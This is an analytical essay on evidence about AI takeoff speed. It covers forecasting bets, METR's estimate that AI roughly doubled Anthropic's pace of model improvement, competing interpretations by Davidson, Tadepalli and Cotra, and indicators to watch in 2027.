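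Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this a probability of about 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. If it happens, the Bayes factor will be at least 2.5 (0.5 ÷ 0.2) in Kokotajlo's favour. If it doesn't, the Bayes factor will be at least 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5) in Erdil's favour. This is a fair test, but we may have to wait two years for the result.

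### The Olympiad gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a short-term question on which they disagreed. They eventually settled on whether an AI would be capable of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his own forecast as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%.

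In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had given this a probability of at least 16% and Christiano 8%, so the Bayes factor is at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally should have raised their trust in Yudkowsky from 50% to about 67%. If no AI had managed gold, the factor in Christiano's favour would have been only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, because both men had thought gold unlikely.

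Christiano wrote beforehand that losing might move him from a 30% chance of a hard (sudden) takeoff to 50%. If an early gold medal is twice as likely in a world heading for a sudden takeoff, it should raise 30% to 46%, so his planned update was about the right size. But there are good reasons to doubt that ratio. Yudkowsky's higher number may have come from a higher opinion of AI's mathematical ability and had little to do with his theory of takeoff. Christiano also pointed out that companies had invested little in AI that proves theorems, so his argument about crowded markets hardly applied. And he had said that a gold medal without the hardest problem should count for less, and neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

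The way AI reached gold looks more like Christiano's theory. In July 2024, a year before AI reached gold, Google DeepMind's systems earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. Gold still came sooner than Christiano had thought likely, which is decent evidence that Yudkowsky had the better forecast for mathematics but weak evidence about takeoff.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A takeoff driven by AI research should be visible inside AI companies before it shows up in GDP. The useful early sign is how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, but until recently outsiders had little evidence of this beyond the companies' own statements.

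METR's November 2026 assessment, which led the *AI 2027* authors to revise their forecasts, estimated this speedup at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

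METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows the score rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models matter a lot to this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That explanation is much less plausible when the internal models are included.

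The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models gave a lower ratio of 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 understates its progress.

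Most of the METR team, but not all, estimated an overall doubling, with a rough range of 1.3 to 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but only for October 2026, since other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

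Anthropic told METR that it redacted most of the key evidence because the details could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which are exactly what a takeoff forecaster would want. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement. The only evidence they can check themselves is the index, which shows hardly any acceleration under some assumptions.

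An earlier episode shows how much wording can hide. In August Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

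### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

METR's findings could change someone's mind about when AI will automate AI research, or about what will happen after that. Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff John Crox later corrected, keeps these apart. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a strong update towards shorter timelines, because AI is already speeding up research more than he had expected and is improving faster. His update towards an intelligence explosion is only moderate, because that depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating when compute is held fixed. The loop runs:

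higher index score → more research labour → more total research effort → higher index score

Here is an invented example of how the links combine. Suppose that one step up in capability triples the amount of research labour, counting AI's work, and that with the same compute this raises total research effort 1.8-fold. If the next step needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it will take 1.5/1.8, or 0.83, times as long, and progress will accelerate. But later steps are usually harder. If the next one needs 2.5 times as much effort, it will take 1.4 times as long, and progress will slow down even though AI is doing more of the work.

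Davidson changes his view most on how index scores translate into research labour. He thinks research labour rose a great deal while scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He would have expected such a modest rise in scores to add much less labour.

Davidson changes his view only slightly on how much extra research labour increases total research effort. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so extra labour may achieve little if computing power is scarce. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme version of this worry. It doesn't test the milder version that Davidson finds more plausible, in which compute limits the speedup to several times today's pace. Six days earlier, he had made the stronger claim that the evidence ruled out strong bottleneck views held by some economists. His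 later, weaker claim is better because researchers also use compute for work other than training.

Davidson becomes a little more optimistic about how much progress a given amount of effort produces, because some of the acceleration came from AI being easier to improve than before. Doubting METR's 80% figure offers a sceptic only limited reassurance. If AI labour did not cause the faster progress, then either effort was more productive than people thought or some other input, such as hiring or experimental compute, grew unusually fast.

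Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion may or may not happen, and he is less convinced that it will than Kokotajlo's group is. Even without one, he expects AI progress to be much faster than it is now once AI research is fully automated.

### Tadepalli's case against superintelligence in 2027

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later changed his mind. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that he thinks people are updating too quickly.

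He suspects experimental compute, meaning the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as opposed to training the final model. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but not this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

Software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If experimental compute is at twice its trend level, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Overall progress also depends on training compute, so it speeds up by a smaller factor, 1.24. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have been foolish not to buy more experimental compute once AI had made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

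Tadepalli's argument depends on experimental compute having risen above its trend, and public figures don't settle whether it has. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes the cost of serving customers, and the fourfold annual growth is steady, so it doesn't show a rise above trend.

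His argument matters for takeoff even if Anthropic bought the extra compute because of AI's success. AI labour can grow as fast as the models improve, but compute costs money and takes time to build. An acceleration that depends on both will be harder to sustain.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as they report. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli's own explainer had used a figure of 7 to show that AI could account for most of the acceleration. The figure refers to *serial labour acceleration*, which Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A value of 4 means AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times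 as fast.

In Greenblatt's model, a value of 7 multiplies the rate of software progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Losing 91% of experimental compute would lower the rate by the same factor, so if the value is right, Anthropic should be willing to give up 91% of that compute, or about 98% of its researchers, to keep its AI. (Extra people help less than extra speed because they have to coordinate, and Tadepalli's numbers imply that sevenfold speed is worth about 49 times the staff.) He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

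OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI in place of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount. Both answers imply an acceleration of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. This is better evidence than the Slack polls, because it is easier for people to call themselves 12 times as productive than to say they would give up nearly all their compute. But it leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it comes from a different company. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

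His most important objection for takeoff is that METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, but not whether this would quickly lead to AI that excels in other fields. People with long timelines usually accept that AI research may be automated, but argue that progress will then run into other limits, such as the difficulty of collecting data on other kinds of work. Someone who thought a superhuman AI researcher had a 20% chance of quickly leading to AI that beats experts in every field should still give it 20% after reading METR's assessment, even if they now expect the AI researcher to arrive years earlier.

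Tadepalli also finds people's updates suspiciously one-sided, and notes that some people posted about feeling physically ill after METR's report. A large update can be reasonable. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so an estimate near 2 should have moved him a lot. But it would be a mistake to shorten timelines after fast results and ignore slow ones. Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind's recent return to the front should have lengthened timelines, because if AI-driven research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He grants that its internal models may still be weaker, since only the gap between public models has visibly closed.

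### Cotra's contrary reading

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calls it the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years.

She believes that Anthropic has already reached the threshold that its stock-market filing said it "may imminently meet". The company's policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speedup seems to meet it. But if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, as METR thinks possible, twice that pace would be less than twice the fastest earlier pace.

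Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace, whereas Tadepalli starts from what researchers say about AI's help. Better software is only one source of overall progress, so it must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes ever more labour. Her final estimate is roughly 10 times, close to the 12 in the Slack polls. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

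The two readings are easier to compare in one formula. If labour and compute are equally important and software is improving 2.5 times as fast, labour uplift multiplied by the ratio of experimental compute to its trend level must equal 2.5², or 6.25. Labour uplift must therefore be 6.25 if experimental compute is on trend, or about 3.1 if it is at twice its trend level. If labour uplift is only 1.3, as the OpenAI survey suggests, experimental compute would have to be nearly five times its trend level, which is hard to believe.

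Tadepalli's figure of 1.3 doesn't fit easily with a true doubling in the pace of progress, but it fits much better with the bottom of METR's range. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, software needs to improve about 1.45 times as fast, and a labour uplift of 1.3 would require experimental compute at just 1.6 times its trend. Cotra's figure of 10 depends just as heavily on the doubling being real and on compute having stayed on trend. The truth is probably somewhere between the two figures. Anthropic could narrow the gap considerably by publishing its experimental compute over time and its researchers' answers to OpenAI's questions.

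### What to watch for in 2027

Some of this evidence may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate compute. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for AI's share of its research. On that extrapolation, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

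In the table below, takeoff is fast if each improvement brings the next one sooner without extra compute. It is slow if progress continues at about its present pace or speeds up only as companies add compute. It is stalled if the recent acceleration fades. The thresholds are rough, and a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would make most of the "stalled" results meaningless. Several rows depend on Anthropic, so together they provide less evidence than the same number of independent rows would.

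| Observation in 2027 | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Stalled takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in the AECI, recently about 29 points | Well over 40 | 25 to 40 | Back towards 15 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, 26% in August 2026 | Over half by July, nearly all by December | Around half by December | Still about a third in December |
| Experimental compute | Progress speeds up while compute stays on trend | Progress speeds up only when compute rises above trend | Progress slows although compute keeps growing |
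| Compute that researchers would give up to keep the latest AI in place of GPT-5.2, 30% at OpenAI | Over 80%, an uplift of about 4 | 40% to 70% | Still about 30% |
| AI's skill at expert work outside AI research, where answers are hard to check | Improves as fast as its skill at AI research | Improves, but lags well behind | Hardly improves |
| Gap between the leading companies | The one with the best internal models pulls away | Stays small | Slower companies catch up with the leader |
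| Growth in world output | About 3% | About 3% | About 3% |
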